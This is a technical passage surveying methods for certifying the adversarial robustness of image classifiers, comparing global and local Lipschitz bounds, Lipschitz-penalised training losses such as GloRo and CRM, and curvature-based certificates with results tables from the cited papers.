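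Xu and Sivaranjani's measurements also give a rough idea of how tight LipLT is. Fazlyab and colleagues prove that on plain ReLU networks LipLT gives the same bound as a method Combettes and Pesquet published in 2020, but computes it much faster. Xu and Sivaranjani included a Combettes and Pesquet bound in their comparison. For 15 layers of 60 neurons, the product bound was 4,524, the Combettes and Pesquet bound 208 and the LipSDP bound 16. If this is the same Combettes and Pesquet bound, LipLT's bound on that network is about 22 times smaller than the product bound but still at least 13 times the true Lipschitz constant.

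### Bounds that hold near one image

A certificate for one image needs a Lipschitz bound only within a ball around that image. A local bound uses the fact that many neurons can't switch on or off inside a small ball. It also accounts for the biases, which LipSDP and the product bound both ignore.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) brought local bounds into training in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*. Their method first computes a range for every neuron's input over the ball. A ReLU neuron whose input stays negative has a constant output, so its row and column can be deleted from the neighbouring weight matrices before the method computes their norms. They also cap ReLU's output, so neurons whose inputs stay above the cap are constant too and can be removed in the same way.

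In the diagonal example, take the input (1, −1) and a ball of radius 0.5. The second neuron is off throughout the ball, so we can delete it. W0 then has norm 10 and W1 has norm 0.1, and their product is 1, the true constant. At the input (1, 1), both neurons stay on, so we can delete neither and the bound is still 100. The function is linear in this ball, so multiplying the two matrices before taking the norm would again give 1.

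ECLipsE-Gen-Local, the method of Xu and Sivaranjani, covers both cases by narrowing the slope range of each neuron. It works through the network layer by layer, taking each neuron's input at the centre of the ball and adding and subtracting the ball's radius times a Lipschitz bound for that neuron. This gives a range for the neuron's input, and therefore for its slope. A tanh neuron whose input lies between 1 and 2 has a slope between 0.07 and 0.42, compared with 0 to 1 over all inputs. A ReLU neuron whose input can't change sign has a slope of exactly 0 or 1. If this holds for every neuron in a layer, the method merges that layer with the next one.

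With these narrower slopes, the method solves a version of the LipSDP problem. It replaces the large semidefinite program with a sequence of small ones, each involving two consecutive layers and a matrix that carries forward the results from earlier layers. The running time grows about linearly with depth, but the bound is somewhat looser because the method fixes each layer's multipliers before it reaches the later layers. Of the three variants, "Acc" uses a multiplier for each neuron, "Fast" uses one for each layer, and "CF" replaces the small programs with a formula.

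Xu and Sivaranjani compared upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant for ReLU networks with random weights, five inputs, two outputs and 60 neurons per layer, using a ball of radius 1. ECLipsE is their earlier global method. The product bounds were 2,694 for the 20-layer network and 106,596 for the 25-layer one.

| Method | Valid | 20 layers: bound | 20 layers: seconds | 25 layers: bound | 25 layers: seconds |
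|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP, multiplier per neuron | everywhere | 1.62 | 211 | 7.95 | 417 |
| LipSDP, multiplier per layer | everywhere | 4.26 | 102 | 30.6 | 186 |
| ECLipsE | everywhere | 4.85 | 37 | 34.2 | 44 |
| ECLipsE-Fast (formula) | everywhere | 24.1 | 0.04 | 270 | 0.05 |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, Acc | in the ball | 3.83 | 55 | 0.002 | 36 |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, Fast | in the ball | 4.69 | 23 | 26.9 | 34 |
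| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, CF | in the ball | 22.6 | 0.31 | 206 | 0.31 |

Local information tightened the bound much more in the 25-layer network than in the 20-layer one, where it helped little. With 25 layers, the Acc bound is about 4,000 times smaller than LipSDP's, presumably because enough neurons had fixed slopes for the method to treat the network as almost linear. With 20 layers, LipSDP's global bound is less than half the local one.

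The radius of the ball matters just as much. For a 30-layer network with a product bound of 3 × 10¹⁰, Acc gave about 940,000 at radius 1, 85,000 at radius 1/5 and 0.009 at radius 1/25. At radius 1/3,125 it gave 0.0015, equal to the slope at the centre of the ball. No valid bound can be smaller than that slope, so the bound was exact at this radius.

A local bound also needs a new calculation for every image, while one global bound covers the whole test set. At the speeds in the table, 10,000 images would take the Fast variant nearly four days on the 25-layer network, and the CF variant about 50 minutes. The published method applies only to fully connected networks, so it can't yet handle the convolutional classifiers commonly used for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Fazlyab and colleagues doubt that local Lipschitz bounds have any advantage over other local verification methods, some of which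 are more accurate for a similar amount of computation.

### Measurements on trained networks

LipLT gives a global bound and takes little enough computation to use on convolutional networks. Fazlyab and colleagues measured its gains on networks they had trained with a LipLT-based loss. They also compared three bounds on how fast the gap between two scores can change: √2 times the whole network's constant, the sum of the two classes' own constants, and the pairwise constant, for which LipLT replaces the last layer with the difference between two of its rows. The figures are averages over all pairs of classes.

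| Dataset | √2 × product bound | √2 × LipLT bound | LipLT, sum of two class constants | LipLT, pairwise constant | First figure ÷ last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,759.63 | 419.83 | 212.68 | 64.10 | 43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 139.75 | 23.43 | 18.30 | 11.26 | 12 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2,057.00 | 60.37 | 14.77 | 9.46 | 217 |

On MNIST, much of the gain comes from treating pairs of classes separately. This alone reduces the product bound about tenfold, from 2,759.63 to an average of 266.08, and LipLT reduces it by a further factor of 4, to 64.10. To certify an image at the usual radius of 1.58, the predicted class's score must exceed another class's by about 101 with the LipLT pairwise bound, compared with about 4,360 with the original bound of 2,759.63. Even with pairwise constants, the product bound certified barely one per cent of the test images at this radius, while LipLT certified a large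 share.

Pairwise constants require much more computation when there are many classes. CIFAR-10 has 45 pairs of classes, while Tiny ImageNet has 19,900. When training on Tiny ImageNet, Fazlyab and colleagues therefore applied LipLT up to the second-to-last layer and multiplied the result by the norm of each row difference.

The ratios in the table depend on how the networks were trained. A loss based on LipLT does not directly penalise the product bound. When Fazlyab and colleagues instead trained a CIFAR-10 network with the product bound in the loss, the two bounds were close.

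Without an effective penalty, LipLT certifies nothing at the usual radii. Fazlyab and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network with a third of their standard penalty, and it had 82.9% clean accuracy, 73.6% PGD accuracy and 0.0% certified accuracy. A Tiny ImageNet network trained with two thirds of the standard penalty had 41.2% clean, 30.6% PGD and 0.0% certified accuracy. LipLT also cannot give useful bounds for deep networks trained in the ordinary way, because it improves on the product bound by at most a factor of 2 per ReLU layer. Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer MNIST network had a product bound of 4.5 million. The network has nine ReLU layers, so LipLT could lower that bound to about 8,800 at best, which is about 80 times the steepest slope they found.

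Local semidefinite bounds are tighter, but not by enough. Xu and Sivaranjani trained two fully connected MNIST classifiers with three hidden layers, one normally and one with a penalty on the slopes at the training images. This penalty doesn't directly limit any global bound. For the normally trained network, the local bound averaged about 17 across 20 test images in a ball of radius 1/256. At radius 1/2, it was 78.71 for all 20 images, so the local information no longer made any difference.

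They computed certificates only for the network with the slope penalty. A local bound holds only inside its ball, so the certified radius cannot exceed the ball's radius. They therefore tried eight ball sizes for each image and kept the best result. The average certified radius was 0.0122, about six times the 0.0020 from the product bound, but the usual MNIST radius is still about 130 times larger. The same network had a failure rate of only 4.25% under a PGD attack with a radius of 0.5, so much of the remaining gap probably comes from the looseness of the bound.

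## Penalising the Lipschitz constant during training

A tighter bound is not enough on its own. As Brau and colleagues point out, training has to push the decision boundary away from the images. The simplest way to do this is to add the bound to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error + λ · K.

The classification error is usually the cross-entropy averaged over the training images, K is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, and λ is a positive weight that the developer chooses.

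The bound K can fall in two ways. The function can become flatter, which lowers the true constant, or the bound can become tighter while the function, and therefore its accuracy, stays the same. In the earlier diagonal example, with W0 = diag(c, 1/c) and W1 = diag(1/c, c), the function is the same for every positive c, but the product bound is c² for c ≥ 1. As c decreases from 10 to 1, the penalty falls steadily from 100λ to λ, and at c = 1 the bound equals the true constant.

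Kuang and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear layers that together leave every input unchanged. The product bound K of such a chain is at least 1, and identity matrices reach that value, so minimising K makes it equal to the chain's true Lipschitz constant. The other layers together form the inverse of the last matrix, WL, so at the minimum ‖WL‖ · ‖WL⁻¹‖ ≤ K = 1. The left-hand side is the condition number of WL, which cannot be less than 1, so WL must stretch every direction equally. The same reasoning covers the remaining layers. The theorem doesn't show that training reaches this minimum, and for networks with activations the evidence is experimental.

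The penalty's gradient gives some reason to expect the same behaviour there, because it acts only on the direction that each layer stretches most. The other singular values can grow until they match the largest without raising K. Weight decay, by contrast, penalises the sum of the squared weights and so shrinks every direction. In the MNIST networks that Kuang and colleagues trained with the product penalty, the singular values of each matrix did cluster near the largest one.

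Leino and colleagues measured the bound and the steepest slope they could find on ordinary networks and on networks trained with GloRo, a loss that contains the product bound and is explained below. The last column gives the steepest slope found within the certification radius of each test image, averaged over the test set.

| Dataset | Training | Product bound | Steepest slope found | Ratio | Steepest slope near test images |
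|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 54,000 | 140 | about 390 | 17.1 |
| MNIST | GloRo | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 12,000,000 | 1,100 | about 11,000 | 96.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo | 15.8 | 11.0 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ordinary | 22,000,000 | 360 | about 61,000 | 40.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | GloRo | 12.5 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

On MNIST, the true Lipschitz constant fell from at least 140 to at most 2.3, and the bound now overstates it by at most a factor of about 1.2. The bound is looser on the harder datasets. Leino and colleagues estimate that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 would rise from 58% to 64% if images were certified using the steepest slope found instead of the upper bound. Such certificates would not be valid, but the gain suggests how much a perfect global bound could add.

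Penalising the Lipschitz constant K helps because of how K interacts with the cross-entropy. A smaller K does not by itself mean larger certified radii, since scaling down all the scores reduces K but leaves every radius unchanged. Suppose an image has two plausible classes and a certified radius of 0.02. If K is 187, the margin is √2 · 187 · 0.02, or about 5.3, and the cross-entropy's gradient with respect to the margin is only 0.5% of its maximum, so the image has almost no effect on training. If K is 5.7, the same radius corresponds to a margin of 0.16 and the gradient is 46% of its maximum, so training continues to move the boundary away from the image.

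Leino and colleagues prove that a global Lipschitz bound can in principle certify as much as a local one, even though a certificate needs a small slope only near the image. If a local bound can certify some finite set of images on one network, then another function exists that gives those images the same labels and whose global constant certifies all of them. In their construction, the score grows in proportion to the distance from the nearest boundary between differently labelled images, which makes the slope the same everywhere. They add that training may not find such a function, and that the computable bound on its constant may be loose.

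### Earlier penalties, with and without certificates

Hein and Andriushchenko proposed one of the first penalties of this kind alongside their 2017 certificate. Their cross-Lipschitz penalty is the average, over the training images and all pairs of classes, of

‖∇Fi(x) − ∇Fj(x)‖²,

where ∇Fi(x) is the gradient of the score of class i at the image x. It targets the same slopes as their certificate but measures them only at the training images, so a certificate still requires a separate upper bound, which they derived for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer.

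Cisse and colleagues introduced Parseval networks in the same year. They added a penalty proportional to ‖WᵀW − I‖² for each layer, which pulls all the singular values of W, and therefore the layer's Lipschitz constant, towards 1. The penalty enforces this only approximately, so the product of the layers' constants can still exceed 1 in a deep network. Later designs build the limit into the layer itself.

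Pauli and colleagues (2021) penalised the much tighter bound from LipSDP by alternating between weight updates and a semidefinite program, which is feasible only for small networks. The product bound takes little compute, but it had a poor reputation by then, partly because of a 2018 experiment by Huster and colleagues. They penalised the weight norms of a two-layer network directly and, according to Leino and colleagues, got subpar results on MNIST.

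Many other penalties make a network harder to attack without making it easier to certify. A gradient penalty, for example, adds the squared slope of the scores at each training image to the loss, but it doesn't limit the slope a short distance away, which may be much larger. Similarly, adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst perturbations that an attack finds, and this loss is only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss.

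Kuang and colleagues compared their MNIST network, trained with the product penalty, with Xu and Sivaranjani's, trained with a slope penalty. The two networks' PGD results were within about one percentage point of each other at every radius tested. But Kuang and colleagues could certify 68% of the test images at radius 0.5 for their network, while the other network's certified radii averaged about 0.01.

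### Losses aimed at the certified radius

A penalty on K is the same for every image, although some images are already safe and others lie close to a boundary. Three later losses use the certificate for each training image, and an example can show how they differ. Suppose a network gives an image of a 4 the scores 5.0 for "4", 3.5 for "9" and 2.0 for "7", and the target radius ε is 1.58. The pairwise Lipschitz constant is 1.2 for 4 against 9 and 1.5 for 4 against 7. Dividing each score margin by its constant gives 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25 and 3.0 / 1.5 = 2.0. The certified radius is the smaller value, 1.25, so the prediction is correct but not certified at the target radius.

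**Lipschitz-margin training.** Tsuzuku and colleagues add a handicap to the score of every wrong class during training and then compute the cross-entropy as usual:

training score of class i = score + √2 · ε · L for every wrong class i.

L bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. The true class stays ahead only if its margin exceeds √2 · ε · L, the same condition required for a certificate at radius ε. The gradient raises the true class's score, lowers each other class's score in proportion to that class's probability, and lowers L.

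If √2 · L is 1.5 in the example, each rival gains 1.58 · 1.5 = 2.37. The scores become 5.0, 5.87 and 4.37, and the probabilities are 0.26, 0.61 and 0.14. The gradient on the score for "7" is therefore 0.14, although 7 cannot overtake 4 within the target radius. With many classes, much of the training effort can go into lowering the scores of rivals like this.

**GloRo.** Leino and colleagues, whose name for the method is short for "globally robust", leave the scores as they are and add one extra class, which stands for "not certified". If the network predicts class j, the extra class gets the score

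y⊥ = maximum over rivals i of (yi + ε · Kij),

where Kij bounds the pairwise Lipschitz constant. The basic version of the method uses the sum of the two classes' own constants instead, which is never smaller than the exact pairwise constant. If the predicted class scores higher than y⊥, no rival can catch up within ε, and the prediction is certified. Otherwise the network returns "not certified". The extra class is never the right answer for a training image, so ordinary cross-entropy over all the classes rewards the network only for predictions that are both correct and certified.

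In the example, "9" could reach 3.5 + 1.58 · 1.2 = 5.40 and "7" could reach 2.0 + 1.58 · 1.5 = 4.37. The extra class therefore scores 5.40, which is more than 5.0, and the network returns "not certified". The four probabilities are:

| | "4" | "9" | "7" | "not certified" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5.00 | 3.50 | 2.00 | 5.40 |
| Probability | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.54 |

The loss is −log 0.36, or about 1.01. Without the extra class it would be 0.24, and the image would soon have little effect on training. The gradient on the score for "4" is −0.64, so training raises it. The gradient on the score for "9" is 0.62, of which 0.54 comes through the extra class, and the gradient on the score for "7" is only 0.02. The gradient on the constant for 4 against 9 is 0.54 · 1.58 = 0.85, while the direct gradient on the constant for 4 against 7 is zero. If training lowers the first constant from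 1.2 to 0.9 and the scores stay the same, the score of the extra class drops to 4.92 and the image is certified.

This loss works, but Leino and colleagues got better results by separating accuracy from robustness:

loss = cross-entropy of the original scores + λ · D(with extra class ‖ without extra class).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The second term is large when the extra class takes much of the probability, and λ sets its weight relative to the first term. A plausible reason for the improvement is that the labels have little effect on the gradient of the simpler loss when the bound is large. If the network misclassifies an image and the true class is the closest rival, the extra class's score is computed from the true class's score. When the extra class also has nearly all the probability, the gradient that lowers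 its score almost cancels the gradient that raises the true class's score.

The extra class also gives a guarantee for the whole input space. Suppose the network uses ε/2 in the formula and assigns real classes to two images at most ε apart. Their midpoint is within ε/2 of both, so it must have the same label as each, and the two labels must agree. Regions assigned different real classes are therefore separated by a band at least ε wide in which the network outputs the extra class.

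**Certified radius maximisation.** Fazlyab and colleagues put the radius itself into the loss, in a method they call CRM. The radius is a minimum over rivals, which would pass gradient to only one rival at a time, so they use a smooth approximation:

R = −(1/t) · log Σ exp(−t · (zy − zi) / Kyi), summed over all rivals i.

Here zy is the score of the true class and t sets the sharpness. R never exceeds the certified radius and, with C classes, falls short of it by at most log(C − 1) / t. The loss for an image is then

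cross-entropy − λ · R,

where the second term applies only if the network classifies the image correctly and its certified radius is at most a cut-off r0. Misclassified images contribute only their cross-entropy, and so do images that are already safe enough.

With t = 5, R is 1.245 in the example, very close to the certified radius of 1.25. The rival "9" gets 98% of the weight. R rises at a rate of 0.98 / 1.2 = 0.81 per unit increase in the score difference between 4 and 9, and at a rate of 0.98 · 1.5 / 1.2² = 1.02 per unit decrease in their pairwise constant. Unlike a penalty on K, the second term does not depend on the overall scale of the scores, because multiplying all the scores by the same number multiplies the score differences and the constants by that number too.

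The approximation spreads weight more evenly across rival classes when the radii are small. On CIFAR-10 the target radius is 0.141 and t is again 5, so a rival class whose boundary lies 0.2 further away than the nearest one still gets more than a third as much weight. Fazlyab and colleagues also trained with the exact minimum and a slightly different penalty function. Clean accuracy rose from 74.8% to 78.3%, but certified accuracy fell from 64.2% to 62.6%. The pairwise constants, which they compute with LipLT, made less difference. Replacing them with √2 times the whole network's constant lowered both accuracies by about one percentage point. These are single training runs, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

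### The product penalty with sine and cosine layers

Kuang and colleagues returned in 2026 to the plain penalty on the product bound, and changed the layers so that less slack could arise in the first place. Their network replaces each activation with a pair: every neuron passes on both the cosine and the sine of its input. A hidden layer followed by the next linear layer computes

A cos(Wx) + B sin(Wx),

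and its product bound is ‖(A B)‖ · ‖W‖, where (A B) is the two matrices side by side.

The slopes of cosine and sine at any point z are −sin z and cos z, whose squares add up to 1. The layer therefore never goes flat, as ReLU does for negative inputs, and never stretches a change in its input. Kuang and colleagues call such a combination saturated. The absolute value is also saturated, because its slope is always −1 or 1.

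The second property concerns biases, which can create cancellations that the product bound misses. For this pair, a bias b is unnecessary, because

cos(z + b) = cos b · cos z − sin b · sin z

and the matching formula for sine express the shifted functions in terms of the unshifted ones. One can absorb the bias by replacing A with A cos b + B sin b, and B with B cos b − A sin b. This is a rotation, so the norm of (A B) stays the same. For one hidden layer with as many neurons as inputs and a W of full rank, Kuang and colleagues prove that the product bound exceeds the true constant by at most a factor of √2 times the condition number of W. The condition on W matters. Two neurons with identical input weights can still cancel if their output weights have opposite signs.

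The first test of the theorem used Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species, with four measurements per flower. Without a penalty, a network with four hidden neurons had a product bound of 179 and a steepest slope of 106. With λ = 0.01, both were 5.84, so the bound was essentially exact. Test accuracy rose from 93.3% to 96.7%, but the test set has only 30 flowers, so the difference is one flower.

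The MNIST network has two hidden layers of 128 neurons. Kuang and colleagues trained it for 80 passes through the training set, computing the spectral norms at every update with an eigenvector calculation, which they found fast enough at this size. They describe a network with 98% accuracy and a Lipschitz constant between 5.5 and 6. The averages over several training runs differ slightly, with an upper bound of 5.69, a steepest slope found of 5.18, and a test accuracy of 98.6%. The penalty lowered the true constant at least tenfold, and the test error also fell slightly, from 1.70% to 1.41%.

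They then varied the activation and the penalty. PGD and certified accuracy in the table are for a radius of 0.5. The tanh combination consists of tanh, its companion sech, and log cosh.

| Penalty | Activation | Product bound | Steepest slope found | Clean | PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | cosine and sine | 187.3 | 59.0 | 98.3% | 87.0% | 0.0% |
| product of norms | cosine and sine | 5.69 | 5.18 | 98.6% | 95.1% | 68.4% |
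| product of norms | tanh combination | 5.24 | 4.78 | 98.7% | 95.6% | 77.0% |
| product of norms | ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) | 5.49 | 4.60 | 98.5% | 94.6% | 71.8% |
| product of norms | absolute value | 5.00 | 4.91 | 98.3% | 92.9% | 78.2% |
| product of norms | ReLU | 6.37 | 5.88 | 98.3% | 92.0% | 54.0% |
| sum of norms | cosine and sine | 11.19 | 9.21 | 98.5% | 93.4% | 13.1% |
| sum of squared weights | cosine and sine | 35.97 | 18.10 | 98.4% | 92.5% | 0.0% |

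The penalty does more to tighten the bound than the sine and cosine layers. With the product penalty, even plain ReLU has a bound within 8% of the steepest slope found, and Kuang and colleagues attribute most of the tightness in networks of this depth to the penalty. The activation still affects how many images can be certified. In networks of the same size, the absolute value certifies 78.2% of the test images and ReLU certifies 54.0%. The cosine and sine pair certifies fewer images than any other saturated option, though it does better under attack than the absolute value.

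The last two rows show again that a network can withstand attacks without having useful certificates. Penalising the sum of squared weights raised PGD accuracy from 87.0% to 92.5%, slightly above that of the ReLU network with the product penalty, but the resulting network had no certified accuracy at this radius. A penalty designed to even out the singular values did no better, with a bound of 35.5. Penalising the sum of the norms came closer to the product penalty, and Kuang and colleagues think that tuning its weight might remove the remaining difference. They ran each alternative at only one weight, so the table may not show the best that each penalty can do.

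Two details make the certified figures hard to compare with those in other papers. Kuang and colleagues describe the images as "normalized". If they divided the pixel values by their standard deviation, about 0.31 on MNIST, a radius of 0.5 corresponds to about 0.15 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. They also say they compare the margin with the radius times the Lipschitz bound. For a bound on the whole list of scores, a valid certificate needs an additional factor of √2. If the code also omits this factor, the certified accuracies are valid only for radii 1.41 times smaller than stated. All the radii they tested are far below the usual 1.58, where a bound of 5.69 would require a margin of 12.7 for a certificate.

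The same loss works for other norms if the spectral norms are replaced with the corresponding matrix norms. For l-infinity, this is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, which makes the penalty's gradient four to five times faster to compute. The penalty lowered the l-infinity bound from about 36,000 to 150, but this was still about three times the steepest slope found, 46, and certified almost no images at a radius of 1/16. For the l1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels, the bound of an absolute-value network fell from 1,405 to 8.35, about 2.2 times the steepest slope found.

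Kuang and colleagues tested only small fully connected networks on Iris and MNIST, so their results don't settle whether the product bound is good enough for training larger networks. Fazlyab and colleagues think it is not. When they used it in the CRM loss in place of LipLT, training brought the product bound close to the LipLT bound, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 74.8% to 62.3% and certified accuracy from 64.2% to 54.7%. The product bound can't be the only cause of this drop, because Leino and colleagues trained a network with the same layer sizes on it and kept 77.0% clean accuracy. They used the GloRo loss and replaced ReLU with activations that sort pairs of values.

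### Choosing the weight of the penalty

Each of these losses must balance fitting the labels against keeping the scores flat. Fazlyab and colleagues varied only λ in the CRM loss on CIFAR-10.

| λ | Clean | PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.2% | 73.5% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 82.9% | 73.6% | 0.0% |
| 15 | 74.8% | 72.3% | 64.2% |
| 20 | 72.0% | 69.7% | 62.7% |
| 50 | 67.3% | 64.9% | 59.7% |

As the penalty weight λ increases from 5 to 15, certified accuracy jumps from zero to its highest value. PGD accuracy is highest at λ = 5, so choosing λ by PGD accuracy would produce a network with no certified robustness. The change is just as abrupt on Tiny ImageNet, where certified accuracy is 0.0% at λ = 100 and 17.8% at λ = 130.

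The form of the CRM loss may explain the jump. Lowering a pairwise constant by 1% raises the radius by about 1% of its current value, which is very little if the radius is tiny. Once the constants are large, the second term hardly reduces them, while the cross-entropy still tends to enlarge the scores. Fazlyab and colleagues had to begin with a short period of ordinary training, one pass through the data on MNIST and ten on the other datasets, because the network otherwise trained poorly or not at all. But in some cases a long initial period prevented the robust training from ever taking effect, which would also fit this explanation.

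A direct penalty on K behaves in the opposite way. Lowering K by 1% reduces the loss by 1% of λK, so the reduction is greatest when K is large. The first gradients can be enormous, but Kuang and colleagues argue that modern optimisers cope with this because they adapt their step size to the gradient.

Too strong a penalty flattens the scores until the network no longer distinguishes the classes. With all weights at zero, K is zero and the cross-entropy for ten classes is log 10, or about 2.30. Any useful network must have a lower total loss than that. At λ = 0.01, the MNIST network of Kuang and colleagues has a total loss well below that, with a training cross-entropy of 0.02 and a penalty of 0.06. At λ = 1, the penalty on the same network would be 5.69, and training could lower the loss by flattening the scores.

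Fazlyab and colleagues' MNIST network collapsed when trained with t = 0.1 and λ = 1,500. Its clean, PGD and certified accuracy were all 11.35%, exactly the share of ones among the test digits. The network had evidently learned to classify every image as a "1", so no perturbation could change its prediction.

Between these extremes, the exact weight can make little difference. On MNIST, certified accuracy stayed between 62.0% and 62.4% for λ from 20 to 40. The cut-off r0 sets the trade-off between clean accuracy and larger radii. With r0 at 1.6, almost equal to the target of 1.58, clean accuracy was 97.3% and certified accuracy 59.3%. Raising r0 to 2.2 gave 96.0% and 62.0%, and raising it to 2.5 lowered both. A cut-off somewhat above the target probably helps because test images tend to have smaller radii than training images. On CIFAR-10, raising r0 from 0.2 to 0.5 lowered clean accuracy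 by eight percentage points and certified accuracy at the target radius by three, because training optimised for radii much larger than the test required.

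## How bounded curvature certifies a smooth network

A Lipschitz certificate divides the margin by the steepest slope the score difference could have anywhere, which assumes that slope all the way from the image to the decision boundary. The slope at the image itself is often much lower, and one backward pass through the network computes it exactly. But a low slope at the image guarantees a low slope nearby only if there is a limit on how fast the slope can change. Networks with smooth activations, such as softplus, sigmoid or tanh, have such a limit. A curvature bound, K, is an upper bound on this rate of change.

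### From a curvature bound to a radius

Let f be the score of the predicted class minus the score of one rival. Let m be its value at the image x, and g the length of its gradient there. At a distance t from the image, the gradient is no longer than g + Kt. Along a straight path of length r, f therefore falls by at most the integral of g + Kt from 0 to r, which is g·r + (K/2)·r². This puts a quadratic floor under the score difference:

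f(x + δ) ≥ m − g·‖δ‖ − (K/2)·‖δ‖².

The rival stays behind as long as the right-hand side is positive. Setting it to zero and taking the positive root gives

radius = (−g + √(g² + 2Km)) / K.

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) derived this closed form in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*. When there are several rival classes, the certified radius is the smallest of the values calculated for each class.

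Suppose m = 1, g = 0.5 and the Lipschitz constant of f is 2. The Lipschitz radius is 1/2 = 0.5. The curvature radius depends on K:

| K | Curvature radius | Slope that the bound allows at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 14.2 |

With no curvature, f is linear and the radius is m/g, the exact distance to the boundary. With K = 1 the radius is twice the Lipschitz radius, with K = 6 the two are equal, and with K = 100 the gradient is of little use. The two radii are equal when the average slope that the curvature bound allows, g + K·r/2, equals the Lipschitz constant L. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, express this condition in terms of distance and state that the gradient-based bound is tighter up to r = 2(L − g)/K. In the example, this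 distance is 3/K, or 0.5 when K = 6.

If both constants are known, the larger of the two radii can be used. Combining the constants gives a slightly larger radius still, because the slope is at most g + Kt and at most L. In the example, the combined radius is 0.59 for K = 6 and 0.51 for K = 100.

When K is large, the radius is close to √(2m/K), so doubling the radius for the same m requires dividing K by four. Like a Lipschitz constant, K is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores.

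### Bounding the curvature of a network

In *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Singla and Feizi (2020) gave the first provable curvature bounds for deep networks. They bound the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, over all inputs. This bounds the curvature because the largest absolute eigenvalue at a point is the greatest rate at which the gradient changes there.

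For a network with one hidden layer, f is a weighted sum of the terms σ(Wj·x + bj), where Wj is the list of weights into neuron j and wj is its weight in the score difference. The Hessian is

Σ wj · σ″(zj) · Wj Wjᵀ, summed over all neurons j,

where zj is the neuron's input. Only σ″, the second derivative of the activation, depends on the image, and it has known limits:

| Activation | Steepest slope | Range of second derivative |
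|---|---|---|
| softplus | 1 | 0 to 0.25 |
| sigmoid | 0.25 | −0.096 to 0.096 |
| tanh | 1 | −0.770 to 0.770 |

Singla and Feizi set each neuron's second derivative to the worse end of its range, given the sign of wj. This produces two fixed matrices that bound the Hessian from above and below at every input, and power iteration finds their extreme eigenvalues.

In a deeper network, the Hessian is a sum with one term per hidden layer, because each layer of activations adds some bending. Let a be the activation's steepest slope and c the largest absolute value of its second derivative. Singla and Feizi's bound is

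K = c · Σ rᵢ² · Sᵢ, summed over the hidden layers i.

Here rᵢ = aⁱ⁻¹ · ‖W1‖ ⋯ ‖Wi‖ is the product bound from the image to the inputs of layer i. Sᵢ bounds how strongly any single neuron in layer i can affect the score difference, and it comes from multiplying the later weight matrices with their entries replaced by their absolute values. rᵢ is squared because scaling a function's input by some factor multiplies its second derivative by the square of that factor. For example, σ(10x) has a slope of 10·σ′(10x) but a second derivative of 100·σ″(10x).

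This formula covers plain, fully connected networks, one score at a time. It would apply to a convolution written out as a full matrix, but Entesari and colleagues consider the computation prohibitive. They replace it with a rule for any two functions applied in sequence:

curvature(whole) ≤ Lip(outer) · curvature(inner) + curvature(outer) · Lip(inner)².

The rule follows from the chain rule, by which the derivative of the composition is the outer derivative times the inner one. Between two inputs a distance d apart, the inner derivative changes by at most curvature(inner) · d. Multiplying this by the outer derivative, whose size is at most Lip(outer), gives the first term. The outer function's inputs move by at most Lip(inner) · d, so its derivative changes by at most curvature(outer) · Lip(inner) · d. Multiplying this by the inner derivative, whose size is at most Lip(inner), gives the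 second term.

Applying the rule layer by layer gives a bound for the whole network. For the residual block Hx + Gφ(Wx), the curvature is at most

c · ‖G‖ · ‖W‖ · (length of the longest row of W).

The term Hx is linear, so it adds no curvature. The norms again come from power iteration, and the Lipschitz constants of the partial networks come from LipLT instead of the plain product. Using the length of the longest row in place of a second ‖W‖ can also tighten the bound. For example, a matrix with 100 identical rows of length 1 has a spectral norm of 10, so the bound contains 10 · 1 instead of 10 · 10.

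The composition rule requires a limit on how fast the slope changes, but not a second derivative at every point. It therefore covers the exponential linear unit (ELU), which in its usual form returns z for positive inputs and eᶻ − 1 for negative ones. The ELU's slope is continuous and changes at a rate of at most 1, although its second derivative jumps from 1 to 0 at zero.

Entesari and colleagues compared the two bounds on a six-layer MNIST network they had trained for low curvature. They computed the radius with Singla and Feizi's procedure in both cases, so only K differed, and their own bound gave the larger radii.

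### Why ReLU networks have no curvature bound

The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Two inputs on either side of zero can be arbitrarily close, but their gradients still differ by a fixed amount, so no finite K exists.

In the example above, suppose the slope is 0.5 at the image and jumps to 2 at a distance t. The boundary is then at a distance of 0.5 + 0.75t. If t can be arbitrarily small, the largest safe radius is 0.5, the same as the Lipschitz radius, so knowing the gradient at the image does not improve the bound.

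The softplus function log(1 + e^(βz))/β approaches ReLU as β grows, but its largest second derivative, β/4, also grows. It is 0.25 at β = 1 and 25 at β = 100.

Singla and Feizi found a partial workaround for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They bound each neuron's output above and below by quadratics over a ball around the image, which gives a single quadratic lower bound on the score difference. They then compute the exact distance from the image to the nearest point where this bound reaches zero, and adjust the ball's size until it is consistent with that distance. Their mean certificate on an ordinary MNIST network was 0.59, compared with 0.50 for CROWN, an established method that bounds the scores above and below by linear functions.

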